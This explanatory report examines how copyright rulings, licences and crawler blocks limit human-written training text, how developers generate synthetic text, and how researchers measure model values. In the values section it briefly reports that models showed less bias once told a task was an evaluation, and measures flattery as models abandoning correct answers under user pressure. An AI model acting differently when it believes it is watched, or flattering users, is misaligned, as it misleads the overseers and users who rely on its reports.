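# Limits on human-written training data, the move to synthetic data, and model values

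## Training data, synthetic text and what counts as a model's values

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from trillions of words of existing text. Until a few years ago, people had written nearly all of that text, including books, news, forum posts and web pages. Publishers and website owners have since limited the human-written text available for training by suing developers, tightening their licence terms and blocking the programs that collect web pages. Developers also train more and more on synthetic text, meaning text that a model wrote or rewrote. One simple account is that legal limits push developers from human writing to synthetic text, and that their models' values change as a result, perhaps for the worse. The opposing view is that synthetic text lets developers choose a model's values more carefully than the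 open web allows.

### How a model learns from text

Training starts with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, are random. Text reaches the network as tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. The network gives every possible next token a probability. The training program compares that forecast with the token that really follows and adjusts the parameters so that the real token would have scored a little higher. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the quantity that training maximises as

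L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens that the model takes into account, and Θ stands for the parameters. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, or to who wrote the text. A judge's sentence and a chatbot's sentence count alike, and an opinion that recurs often in the training text becomes more probable in the output.

Developers do this in stages. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data for every stage. Pretraining, the broad first stage, used 5.93 trillion tokens. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that 76 percent of these came from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. Academic papers and computer code made up most of the rest. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned grammar, facts and styles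 of argument but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

Mid-training comes between pretraining and post-training, but the term has no settled definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it to a 2024 OpenAI job description. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any intermediate phase with more specialised text than pretraining and more text than post-training. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, which its developers selected to improve mathematics, code and question answering. About 57.5 billion of those tokens came from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic. They don't label any of their pretraining sources synthetic.

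Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference tuning, it receives a better and a worse answer to the same question, and training shifts probability towards the better one. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for Olmo 3 at 45 billion tokens, less than one percent of the total.

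A small share of the tokens can still have a large effect. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models on one of two datasets: WildChat, which records conversations between people and ChatGPT, or Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers. They saved copies of each model during training and asked every copy 550 contentious questions. In a small Llama 3 model trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it within the first tenth of the training steps. The same model trained on Alpaca hardly became more neutral (0.01) and instead became more supportive of immigration (0.15). Preference tuning afterwards usually changed stances less, because the better and worse answers in a common dataset expressed nearly the same values. One method, however, raised support on climate change by 0.27. Preference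 tuning also reshaped the models' stances when the researchers built answer pairs that differed in values.

Evidence suggests that pretraining matters for values, at least where stereotypes are concerned. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 saved copies of models from all stages of training. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as one describing Italy as full of lazy people and the same sentence with "diligent" instead, and recorded which of the two each model assigned a higher probability. In the smallest Olmo 2 model, the preference for the stereotype formed within the first 7 percent of pretraining and then stayed roughly level through mid-training and post-training.

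These two results are compatible because Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining and measured the stance of a finished answer, whereas Yahia and colleagues measured the probability of a sentence that the model may never produce. A model can learn to answer politely about Italians and still keep the association. Pretraining can also affect a model's visible behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding pretraining text that portrays AI systems favourably improved a model's later conduct, and that the improvement persisted after post-training.

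In almost every comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), the base model matched human behaviour better than the assistant its developer built from it. Researchers therefore have to rule out the post-training method as the cause before they blame synthetic text for a model's distance from human opinion.

### Where synthetic text comes from

Developers generate some synthetic text on purpose. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 practitioners and experts at 14 organisations in the United States during 2024. The interviewees used one model to write training or test material for another, such as legal documents or medical records that privacy rules kept out of reach. Their reasons included data scarcity, scale, performance and control. Most checked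 the results by "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". The researchers caution that real and synthetic data lie on a spectrum. Olmo 3's mid-training text, for example, includes question-and-answer pairs derived from Reddit and Wikipedia, with largely human content in machine-generated wording.

A developer can also train on the output of another company's model. Training a student model on a stronger model's output is called distillation, and companies routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, extended the accusation to six companies in their joint advisory on *Industrial-Scale Distillation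 Campaigns* (2026). Both documents call distillation itself legitimate, and much of it happens openly. For example, Olmo 3's mid-training text contains published reasoning traces from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. Training on another company's model matters for values because that company shaped the model that wrote the text, and it had its own aims.

Finally, web crawls collect machine-written pages for which nobody at the developer chose the generator or wrote the prompt. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots, ran automatic detectors over them and corrected for the detectors' errors. In August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that a model had generated or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in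 the two years before. It was 27.5 percent on the least-linked sites and 11.6 percent on the most central ones. If each generation of models trains on the previous one's output, rare content may disappear, which researchers call model collapse.

The 24 percent is a share of pages, including pages that a person wrote and a model edited, so it does not give the share of machine-written words in a training set. That share also depends on when the text was collected and how it was filtered. Olmo 3's web text stops at December 2024, before the fastest growth. But its developers trained their quality filter to prefer pages that resemble a set of good examples, which included WildChat, so the filter may well favour pages that read like a chatbot's answers.

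### What a model's values are and how to measure them

In this report, a model's values are the positions it takes and the dispositions it shows. A position is a stance on a contested question, which Bhatia and colleagues define as the average probability of each stance (support, oppose or neutral) across the model's answers on a topic. For example, "Should we stop immigration?" tests a model's values, whereas the factual question "What is the current immigration rate?" does not. A disposition is a stable tendency in behaviour, such as refusing, hedging or flattering. This definition of values leaves open whether a model believes or wants anything.

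Measuring values is hard because there is no correct answer to score against. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) point out that economists have long faced the same problem when they ask people what cleaner water is worth to them. Economists therefore test whether the answers are consistent with theory. For example, willingness to pay should fall as the price rises and should respond to income. Alexander and Kling gave a water-quality survey to six models. Two older models failed the most basic test. The two newest passed all of these theoretical tests that the researchers could score, but differed from each other on convergent validity, which is whether different measures of the same thing agree.

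The most common way to measure a model's values is to give it questionnaires that researchers give to people. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) lists many such studies, including one that gave ten models a questionnaire on national cultures and found that their answers mostly fell in a moderate middle range, closest to the United States. This method has the great advantage of allowing comparison with human answers, but a model's answers depend on how the questions are asked. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), all seven models with more than a billion parameters shifted position on a political questionnaire when the researchers changed the language, the phrasing of the instructions or the order of the options. A single answer mixes random variation and sensitivity to wording with any real leaning the model has, according to *Measurement Validity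 in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), and only repeated questioning can separate them.

Forced choices avoid vague answers. A typical prompt, printed in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), describes two states of the world, and the model must reply only "A" or "B" to show which it would prefer. Researchers compute a ranking from many such choices. Zhou and Ackerman did this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), and the rankings predicted 94 percent of the choices they had held back. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the piece won a competition. Judges who did not know about the promise picked the piece written for the preferred outcome 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. The judges could detect differences in quality, since in 77 percent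 of comparisons they picked the piece written after the model was simply urged to do well.

So a coherent ranking of preferences can have no effect on how well a model works. This may be partly because the question format hides indifference. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" in concrete scenarios, many did so consistently, and the correlation between their choices and their stated values fell to zero or below. However, the models Zhou and Ackerman tested wrote worse pieces when success would fund something plainly harmful, so these coarser values did affect their work.

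The remaining method is to observe what a model does. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) measures flattery by counting how often a model abandons a correct answer to a factual question when the user insists on a different one. *Values in the Wild* (2025) identified 3,307 distinct values in an assistant's real conversations. Behaviour is the closest evidence of what users encounter, but a model may behave better in a staged test that it can recognise as a test than in ordinary use. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), a note about a donation biased models' answers, and a second note saying that the task was an evaluation greatly reduced the bias.

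All of these methods can describe one model or a whole population of models, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose ten models face a question with ten reasonable positions. If each model always gives one position and no two give the same, every single model is as narrow as it could be while the population covers everything. If instead each model spreads its answers evenly over all ten, every model is broad and no model differs from its neighbour. Pool the answers and the two cases look identical. In the notation of information theory,

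H(A) = H(A | M) + I(A; M)

where H(A) is the variety of the pooled answers, H(A | M) the average variety within a model, and I(A; M) the part that comes from differences between models. Synthetic text could lower one term and leave the other alone. If many developers trained on one popular generator's output, for instance, their models might grow alike without any of them growing more repetitive.

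*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which reported that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, kept the two measures separate. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined its evidence and objected, among other things, that nobody had collected human answers for comparison. Their own data show how a pooled figure can mislead. They asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 50 times each. Four fifths of the answers used a river. The answers also included many rarer images, but these came largely from five models that listed several metaphors in a single answer.

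### The chain to be tested

The story that leads from legal limits to altered values consists of four claims, and each can fail on its own.

1. *Limits reduce the usable human-written text.* This fails if courts allow the copying, as the US rule of fair use sometimes does, or if the text that owners withhold is a small part of the supply.
2. *Developers replace the missing text with synthetic text.* This fails if they would have used synthetic text anyway. Olmo 3's developers had a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens for pretraining, discarded a good deal of it as low in quality, and still filled more than half of mid-training with synthetic material. A general shortage of web text cannot explain that choice, though a shortage of good worked mathematics might.
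3. *Synthetic text changes a model's values.* This fails if the text is mostly mathematics and code with no bearing on values, or if later training overrides its influence.
4. *Outsiders find the change harder to see.* This fails if developers keep and publish records. The author of a web page is often unknown, whereas a developer who generates a document can store the prompt, the generator's name and the source passage along with it.

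The claim that copyright law alters the values of models depends on the first three all being true. Worries about oversight depend only on the last two, so they would still apply even if courts settled every copyright dispute in the developers' favour.

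## Court rulings, licences and crawler blocks that limit human-written text

A developer has to copy a text to train on it, and copyright gives the owner control over copying. No US statute says whether training needs the owner's permission, so judges apply fair use case by case. EU law has an explicit exception for automated analysis of text, but owners can opt out of it. Website owners can also block crawlers or charge for access without going to court. Only some of these limits forbid training itself. Others restrict how a developer gets the text, and a few are requests that a crawler can ignore.

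### Fair use in Bartz and Kadrey

US judges weigh four factors when deciding whether copying is fair use. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. The second is the nature of the copied work, with novels getting stronger protection than factual texts. The third is how much the user copied, compared with what the purpose required. The fourth is the effect on the market for the original, including markets the owner has not yet entered but plausibly could. No factor settles a case alone, though the first and fourth usually carry the most weight. The developer has to prove that its copying was fair use.

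*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows why it matters which copies a court considers. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and had also bought and scanned printed ones. It kept them in a permanent central library, from which it drew its training sets. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in Northern California, held that training on the books was fair use. He reasoned that the model learned from them in order to write something different, and the authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their work. They argued that training would flood the market with competing books, but Alsup replied that the same could be said of teaching schoolchildren to write.

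He treated the pirated library as a separate use and ruled that it was not fair use, because Anthropic meant to keep the books whether or not it trained on them, and each download replaced a copy it could have bought. A jury would have set the damages. US law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so with millions of books Anthropic risked enormous damages. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the court's final approval to July 2026 and notes that Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files.

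The settlement is closer to a payment for pirating books than for training on them, although it is often taken as the latter. It covers past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for the future. Because the case ended before any appeal, Alsup's ruling on training does not bind other courts. Under that ruling, a developer can still train on books if it pays for a copy of each.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge of the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate sites. Like Alsup, Chhabria found the training highly transformative, and he ruled for Meta. But he thought Alsup had brushed aside the most important question, which was how the model would affect the market for books.

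Chhabria considered three ways in which training might harm that market. First, the model might reproduce the books, but the authors' own expert could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of them. Second, the authors might lose licence fees, which Chhabria refused to count for reasons explained below. Third, the model might produce so many competing works that the originals sell less, even if none of the new works copies them. Chhabria expected this third theory, called market dilution, to succeed in many cases. He expected the damage to vary by type of writing, and thought large numbers of machine-written romance or spy novels could badly hurt human authors in those genres. The thirteen authors lost because they had barely argued market dilution and had offered no meaningful evidence for it.

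The two judges disagree about what copyright is for. Alsup held that it protects an author's expression against copying, and that it is meant to encourage competition from new, non-infringing books. Chhabria replied that the fourth fair-use factor concerns effects on the market, and that no schoolchild can turn what they have read into millions of competing works. The US Copyright Office took a similar position to Chhabria's in a May 2025 report. If higher courts agree, fair use will depend on sales evidence, and developers could lose access to some kinds of writing while keeping others. No plaintiff in either suit has yet won on this theory at trial or on appeal, and Chhabria's judgment covers only the thirteen authors who sued.

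### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first US appeals court ruling on AI training came in a case between Thomson Reuters and Ross Intelligence over a legal search engine. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. Ross, a startup, wanted to answer lawyers' plain-language questions with passages from about ten million court opinions. Nobody owns copyright in those opinions, but Ross found it difficult to teach its system which passage answers which question.

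Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit appeals court's opinion, describes the memos. Each posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from opinions, which the writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used Westlaw's headnotes to help frame the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore got the Westlaw editors' judgement about which passage supports which point, as well as some wording.

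Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes whose matching questions closely resembled them but differed from the underlying opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the texts and found 2,243 headnotes for which no reasonable juror could deny copying. Most of the copying took the form of reworded questions, and a later section discusses the consequences for rewritten training text.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld Bibas's ruling for Thomson Reuters. It first found the headnotes original enough for copyright because of the choices editors make. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work...* (2026), editors decide which legal issue to cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to word the point so that it stands on its own. The court did not decide whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly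 would qualify, because none of the 2,243 headnotes did that.

Ross argued that its use of the headnotes was fair because it gave them a new purpose. Westlaw shows them to lawyers, whereas Ross used them only in training and never displayed them. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court treated training as an intermediate step and looked at what that step was for. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that does the same. The use was therefore "minimally transformative, at best".

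Two lines of earlier cases had seemed to favour Ross, but its copying differed from the copying in both. In the Google Books litigation, courts let Google scan whole libraries because its search tool served a different purpose from the books and could even lead readers to buy them. Ross meant to replace Westlaw, advertised against it and won over some of its law-firm customers. In several software cases, courts allowed copying that programmers needed to make programs work together. Ross had no such need because it could have written its questions from the free opinions, and the court said that "ease is not a justification for copying".

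The other factors mostly followed from there. The second leaned slightly towards Ross, since headnotes are published and largely factual. On the third, Ross pointed out that it had taken a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court treated each headnote as a complete work and asked whether Ross had needed any of them. On the fourth, Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. Set beside the two California rulings, the outcome differs on all four factors:

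| Factor | *Bartz* (training copies only) | *Kadrey* | *Ross* (on appeal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | for the developer | for the developer | for the owner |
| Nature of the work | for the owners | for the owners | slightly for the developer |
| Amount copied | for the developer | for the developer | for the owner |
| Market effect | for the developer | for the developer, for lack of evidence | for the owner |

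Much of that difference comes from the product. Ross's system returned existing passages rather than writing new text, and the court stressed that it was not generative AI. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court's reasoning about purpose applies poorly to a chatbot trained on novels, which has many uses that no novel serves. It applies better where the product does the same job as its training text, as when a chatbot trained on news answers questions about the news. The ruling binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but judges in New York and California, where most of the large cases are, can choose whether to follow it. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

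Two advocacy groups with similar names took opposite views of the ruling. Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, had already filed a brief supporting Ross (Authors Alliance, 2025). In the group's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen argues that the court got merger wrong and did "a disservice to fair use". Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect an expression when the underlying idea can be put in only a few ways, because protecting the words would in effect protect the idea. The objection has some force for headnotes, because Westlaw tells its editors to follow the court's language closely and to keep each note to 800 characters where possible, which leaves them little room to vary the wording.

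The Copyright Alliance, which speaks for copyright owners, welcomed the result. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) warns that the court's reasoning could be used against generative AI companies. Both this warning and Hansen's complaint about merger could be right, because Hansen addresses what copyright protects and Madigan addresses what a defendant may do with protected text. If Hansen is right, the court has extended protection to short factual summaries, which developers value. How far Madigan's warning applies depends on how many chatbots a judge will regard as substitutes for what they trained on.

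### The disputed role of a licensing market

Some press reports drew a much broader rule from *Ross*. Mills writes that, under the ruling, training is not fair use wherever a licensing market for the material exists or is emerging. That rule would cover nearly all the books, news and forum posts for which publishers now sell training licences.

The opinion states a narrower holding. Montgomery-Reeves gives the grounds as the headnotes' creative spark and Ross's ambition to compete directly by using them for a highly similar purpose, and does not include licensing. Brinsa's factor-by-factor account likewise explains the fourth factor by substitution. Mills quotes the court as finding that the market for licensing headnotes as training text "is rapidly developing". Such a finding would add weight to the fourth factor, but it would not be a rule that decides cases. Mills makes only the weaker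 claim later in the article. The article also reads as though the Third Circuit had affirmed *Bartz*, a California case that the court never heard, so it is a poor authority for a new rule of law.

The idea behind the report is still a serious one, and judges disagree about it. Any unpaid use deprives the owner of a fee they could have charged. If such lost fees always counted as market harm, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case, and the argument would be circular. Alsup and Chhabria therefore refused to count them. Bibas did count a potential market in his 2025 trial ruling in *Ross*. Sookman (2025), in *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross*, quotes him calling the potential market for data to train legal AIs "obvious". Two years earlier, Bibas had wanted a jury to decide whether Thomson Reuters would ever sell its headnotes for that purpose,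 but by 2025 he found his earlier doubts unpersuasive.

Dunning and Bepko (2026), in *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, separate two kinds of harm in the *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* ruling: harm to Westlaw's existing research business and harm to the potential market for training data. Ross would probably have lost on the first alone, so the case is a weak test of the second. Thomson Reuters's position was also stronger because it already trained its own search products on the headnotes.

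A working market would weaken the charge of circularity, because courts have long counted lost licence fees as harm where owners actually sell such licences. The Copyright Office made a similar argument in its May 2025 report, as did Tech Policy Press' *How the Emerging Market for AI Training Data Is Eroding Big Tech's Fair Use Copyright Defense*. The article cites a deal with the publisher HarperCollins and new agencies that sell training rights for authors. Its writer had signed up with one of these agencies. If judges accept the argument, every licence a developer buys becomes evidence against developers that did not buy one.

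### The pending cases against OpenAI

None of the three rulings settles the largest group of cases. *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2025), from the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, counted 65 US copyright suits against AI companies by 5 December 2025. The Authors Guild and novelists such as John Grisham and George R. R. Martin sued OpenAI and Microsoft in September 2023. The New York Times followed in December. In April 2025 a judicial panel brought the main OpenAI cases together in Manhattan before Judge Sidney Stein.

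The Times alleges that OpenAI's models can reproduce its articles verbatim. The book authors in the California cases, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, either did not allege copied output or could not show it, which helped the developers in both cases. OpenAI replies that training is fair use and that its products do not substitute for a newspaper. After *Ross*, its defence depends more on the second claim. Stein let the main infringement claims go forward in 2025, but that means only that they were plausible enough to examine. In late October 2026, Mills described the cases that would test generative AI directly as still moving through the courts.

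### Europe's opt-out

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work, including commercial developers, copy it for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that extracts information such as patterns and trends. Owners can opt out by expressly reserving the right, and for online text the reservation has to be machine-readable. A separate exception lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine text for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out of it.

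Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. What counts as machine-readable has been disputed in court. A photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION, a German non-profit that builds training datasets, for copying a picture from a stock-photo site whose terms of use forbade automated collection. In December 2025 the higher regional court in Hamburg ruled for LAION, holding, among other things, that a reservation in ordinary prose was not machine-readable in 2021, when the copying took place. Software now reads prose well, so a court might rule differently on more recent copying.

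It is less certain how far the exception covers generative models. In November 2025 a Munich court decided *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Simple prompts made ChatGPT repeat the lyrics almost word for word, and the court concluded that the model's parameters contained copies of them. It accepted that the exception covers copies made to analyse text, but held that it does not cover lasting copies inside the model. OpenAI could appeal. On the court's reasoning, a developer whose model learned from the lyrics without memorising them might have stayed within the law.

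A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London had taken the opposite view of what a model contains. Getty said that Stability had trained an image generator on Getty's photographs. During the trial, Getty dropped its central claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. Its remaining copyright argument was that the finished model was itself an "infringing copy". The judge rejected this because the model did not store the photographs. Getty won only a narrow point about its trade marks appearing in some generated images. The judgment applies British law, which has no equivalent of the EU's commercial exception. It leaves open whether training in Britain would infringe, but suggests that a developer can avoid the question by training elsewhere.

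The EU's Court of Justice received its first case on generative AI in 2025, when a Hungarian court referred *Like Company v. Google*. A news publisher objects that Google's chatbot reproduced parts of its articles. The Hungarian court asked whether training involves copying in the legal sense and, if so, whether the text-and-data-mining exception permits it. The Munich court had answered these questions in its own case without a referral.

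### Robots.txt and paid crawling

Most website owners will never sue, and rely instead on robots.txt, a text file that lists which parts of a site crawlers should avoid. The convention dates from 1994. Under its official specification, the rules are not a form of access authorisation, and a crawler's operator can choose whether to comply. The owner has to name each crawler or exclude them all, so a ban on OpenAI's GPTBot doesn't apply to a crawler with another name. The ban also doesn't affect copies collected before it was added.

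Many owners began to use these files against AI developers in 2023. In an audit published in 2024, the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, examined about 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training datasets. In the most important sources, the share of tokens under a full restriction rose from less than 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in about a year. Across all of one dataset, C4, the share was only about 5 percent, because most of the web consists of small sites whose owners had changed nothing. These restrictions are instructions to crawlers and did not remove text from existing datasets.

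*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites with those of sites known for misinformation. The share of reputable sites that barred at least one AI crawler rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share was about 9 percent. A crawler that obeyed every robots.txt file would therefore lose access to reputable news much faster than to misinformation. The training data may not shift as much, because developers filter pages for quality and some buy the missing journalism under licence.

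Many crawlers ignore robots.txt. TollBit, a company that sells paid access to websites, reported that about 13 percent of AI bot requests ignored the file in the second quarter of 2025, compared with 3.3 percent two quarters earlier. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and its count includes bots that fetch a page to answer a user's question, so it does not measure copying for training. Kim, Bock, Luo and colleagues at Duke University also found non-compliance in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025). They changed the instructions on their institution's websites and tracked how 130 self-identified bots responded over 40 days. Bots complied less as the instructions became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

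A robots.txt file has little legal force by itself in the US. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to a work, and the publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had done this by ignoring its robots.txt file. Judge Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025, comparing the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. The claim is stronger when a crawler gets past an actual barrier, such as a paywall or a system that detects and blocks bots. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers made a claim of this kind when they sued Anthropic on 19 October 2026, alleging that it scraped their sites in breach of their terms and circumvented technical protection measures.

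Website owners have therefore begun to block AI crawlers instead of just asking them to stay away. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, started blocking AI crawlers by default on newly registered sites in July 2025. It also began testing Pay per Crawl, which delivers a page to a crawler only if the crawler's operator agrees to pay the site's price. Cloudflare can block crawlers that ignore a site's instructions, but only if it recognises them. In August 2025 it accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its bot as an ordinary browser to reach pages that had barred it. Perplexity disputed the account.

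### Licensing deals

The first AI lawsuits and the first large licences came at almost the same time, which *AI Litigation v Licensing* (2025) calls unconventional. Press reports put Google's agreement with Reddit at about $60 million a year, OpenAI's with News Corp at more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon's with the New York Times, which was suing OpenAI at the time, at $20 to $25 million a year. HarperCollins gave its authors the option of licensing their books to a technology company for three years at $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher.

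Unlike a court ruling, these contracts open a source to whoever pays, and they give its owner more reason to block everyone else. Fully exclusive deals seem uncommon, and Reddit has sold access to both Google and OpenAI. But Reddit also tightened its robots.txt file in 2024 and sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its site without a licence. A university or small company may lose access to a source that the largest developers continue to train on.

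Price also limits how much text developers can license. A trillion tokens equals about 7.5 million books of 100,000 words each. Licensing them at HarperCollins's rate would cost more than $37 billion, and Olmo 3 used almost six trillion tokens in pretraining alone. Web pages are far cheaper than books, and large buyers negotiate. Even so, at anything near these prices, a developer can afford to license selected sources, such as a newspaper archive or a publisher's backlist, but not enough text to replace the open web.

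## How synthetic training text is made and how much is used

Rewriting web pages that a developer already holds costs far less than licensing books, though it only rewords existing text and adds no new books. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens of rewritten web text that took about 14,700 chip-hours to generate. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026), NVIDIA researcher Tramel puts the rental price of such a chip at $2.50 to $3 an hour. At that price, a billion tokens of FinePhrase cost less than $100 to generate.

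Developers make synthetic text in four main ways. They rephrase existing pages, write new text from a small set of seeds, collect reasoning from a stronger model, or train a model on its own answers that pass a check. The process is much the same each time. Developers choose the seed text, prompt a generator model, filter the output and mix the result with human-written text.

### From seed text to training mix

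For rephrasing, the seed text is usually a web page, whose human author supplies the facts, arguments and opinions. Models often help to choose the page. Niklaus and colleagues drew on FineWeb, a filtered copy of the crawled web, and used a classifier trained on a Llama model's ratings to score each page's educational value from 0 to 5. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method, which the Korean company SK Telecom used to choose text for its model A.X K2. A large model rated a sample of pages, and a small classifier trained on those ratings scored the rest. SK Telecom accepted lower scores in fields where much of the knowledge is rare. A well-written page about grief or local politics may still score badly on educational value.

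Next, someone at the developer writes a prompt, and a program sends it to the generator with each seed text in turn. Prompts can be very short. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) tested one that begins "Summarize the following text. Directly start with the summary." Others prescribe a format. To get a list of frequently asked questions, Niklaus and colleagues told the generator to move from foundational questions to advanced ones and to make the list understandable without the source. People therefore choose the form of the text but leave the wording to the generator, along with the choice of what to omit if the prompt asks for a shorter or reorganised text.

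Filters then discard bad output, or developers use the same criteria to train the generator to produce less of it. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, took the second route and rewarded their generator for three things:

- *Quality.* A small model rates the text on criteria such as coherence and focus.
- *Faithfulness.* A rephrased text must be close to the source in meaning and structure and at most 1.25 times as long. When the generator changes the format, for example into questions and answers, a judge model decides whether the result is faithful. The judge learned this from 10,000 labels by Google's Gemini.
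- *Influence.* The generator earns more for text that the student model finds easier to predict after practising on a reference dataset, a sign that the text is useful to the student at that point.

People chose these criteria, but models apply nearly all of them.

In the last step, developers mix the synthetic text with human-written text that has not been reworded. They choose the proportions and can include both an original page and its rewritten version.

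### Rephrasing web pages

The main rephrasing projects differ mostly in their prompts. For Nemotron-CC, a dataset built from Common Crawl, NVIDIA had models turn pages into question-and-answer pairs, textbook-like passages, condensed versions, Wikipedia-style paraphrases and lists of facts. FinePhrase consists of maths problems, tables, tutorials and lists of frequently asked questions. BeyondWeb, a method developed by Maini and colleagues at the data company DatologyAI, changes the format and style of text and restructures it to fit more information into each token.

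A factual sentence can survive such treatment well. In an example from Yu and Xiong, the source places the origin of the Delphi method in the US military of the 1950s and 1960s. The generator turned this into a question about the method's origin and an answer with the same place, dates and purpose. Opinionated writing has more to lose, as the following invented illustration shows. The original is a parent's complaint:

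> The council shut the Mill Street library in March to save £90,000 a year. That is a miserable bargain. My son learned to read there, and no app will replace Mrs Okafor at the front desk. The council should reopen it, and the councillors who voted for this should have to explain themselves.

A generator might turn it into three questions and answers:

| Rewritten text | Lost | Added |
|---|---|---|
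| Why did the council close the Mill Street library? It closed the library in March to save £90,000 a year. | The verdict that this was a "miserable bargain" | Nothing |
| Why do some residents oppose the closure? They say the library helped children learn to read and that digital tools cannot fully replace its staff. | The parent's "I", the son and Mrs Okafor | "Some residents", though only one person was writing; "fully", which softens the claim |
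| What should the council consider? It should weigh the savings against the library's value to the community. | The demand to reopen the library and hold the councillors to account | Advice to weigh both sides, which the parent never gave |

The first answer is accurate, and an automatic check for similar meaning might pass all three. But the rewritten text leaves out which side the parent took. Another prompt could keep more of the original. REWIRE, a method for rephrasing low-quality pages, prompts the generator to write in the original author's voice. The loss also matters less if the parent's own paragraph stays in the training mix.

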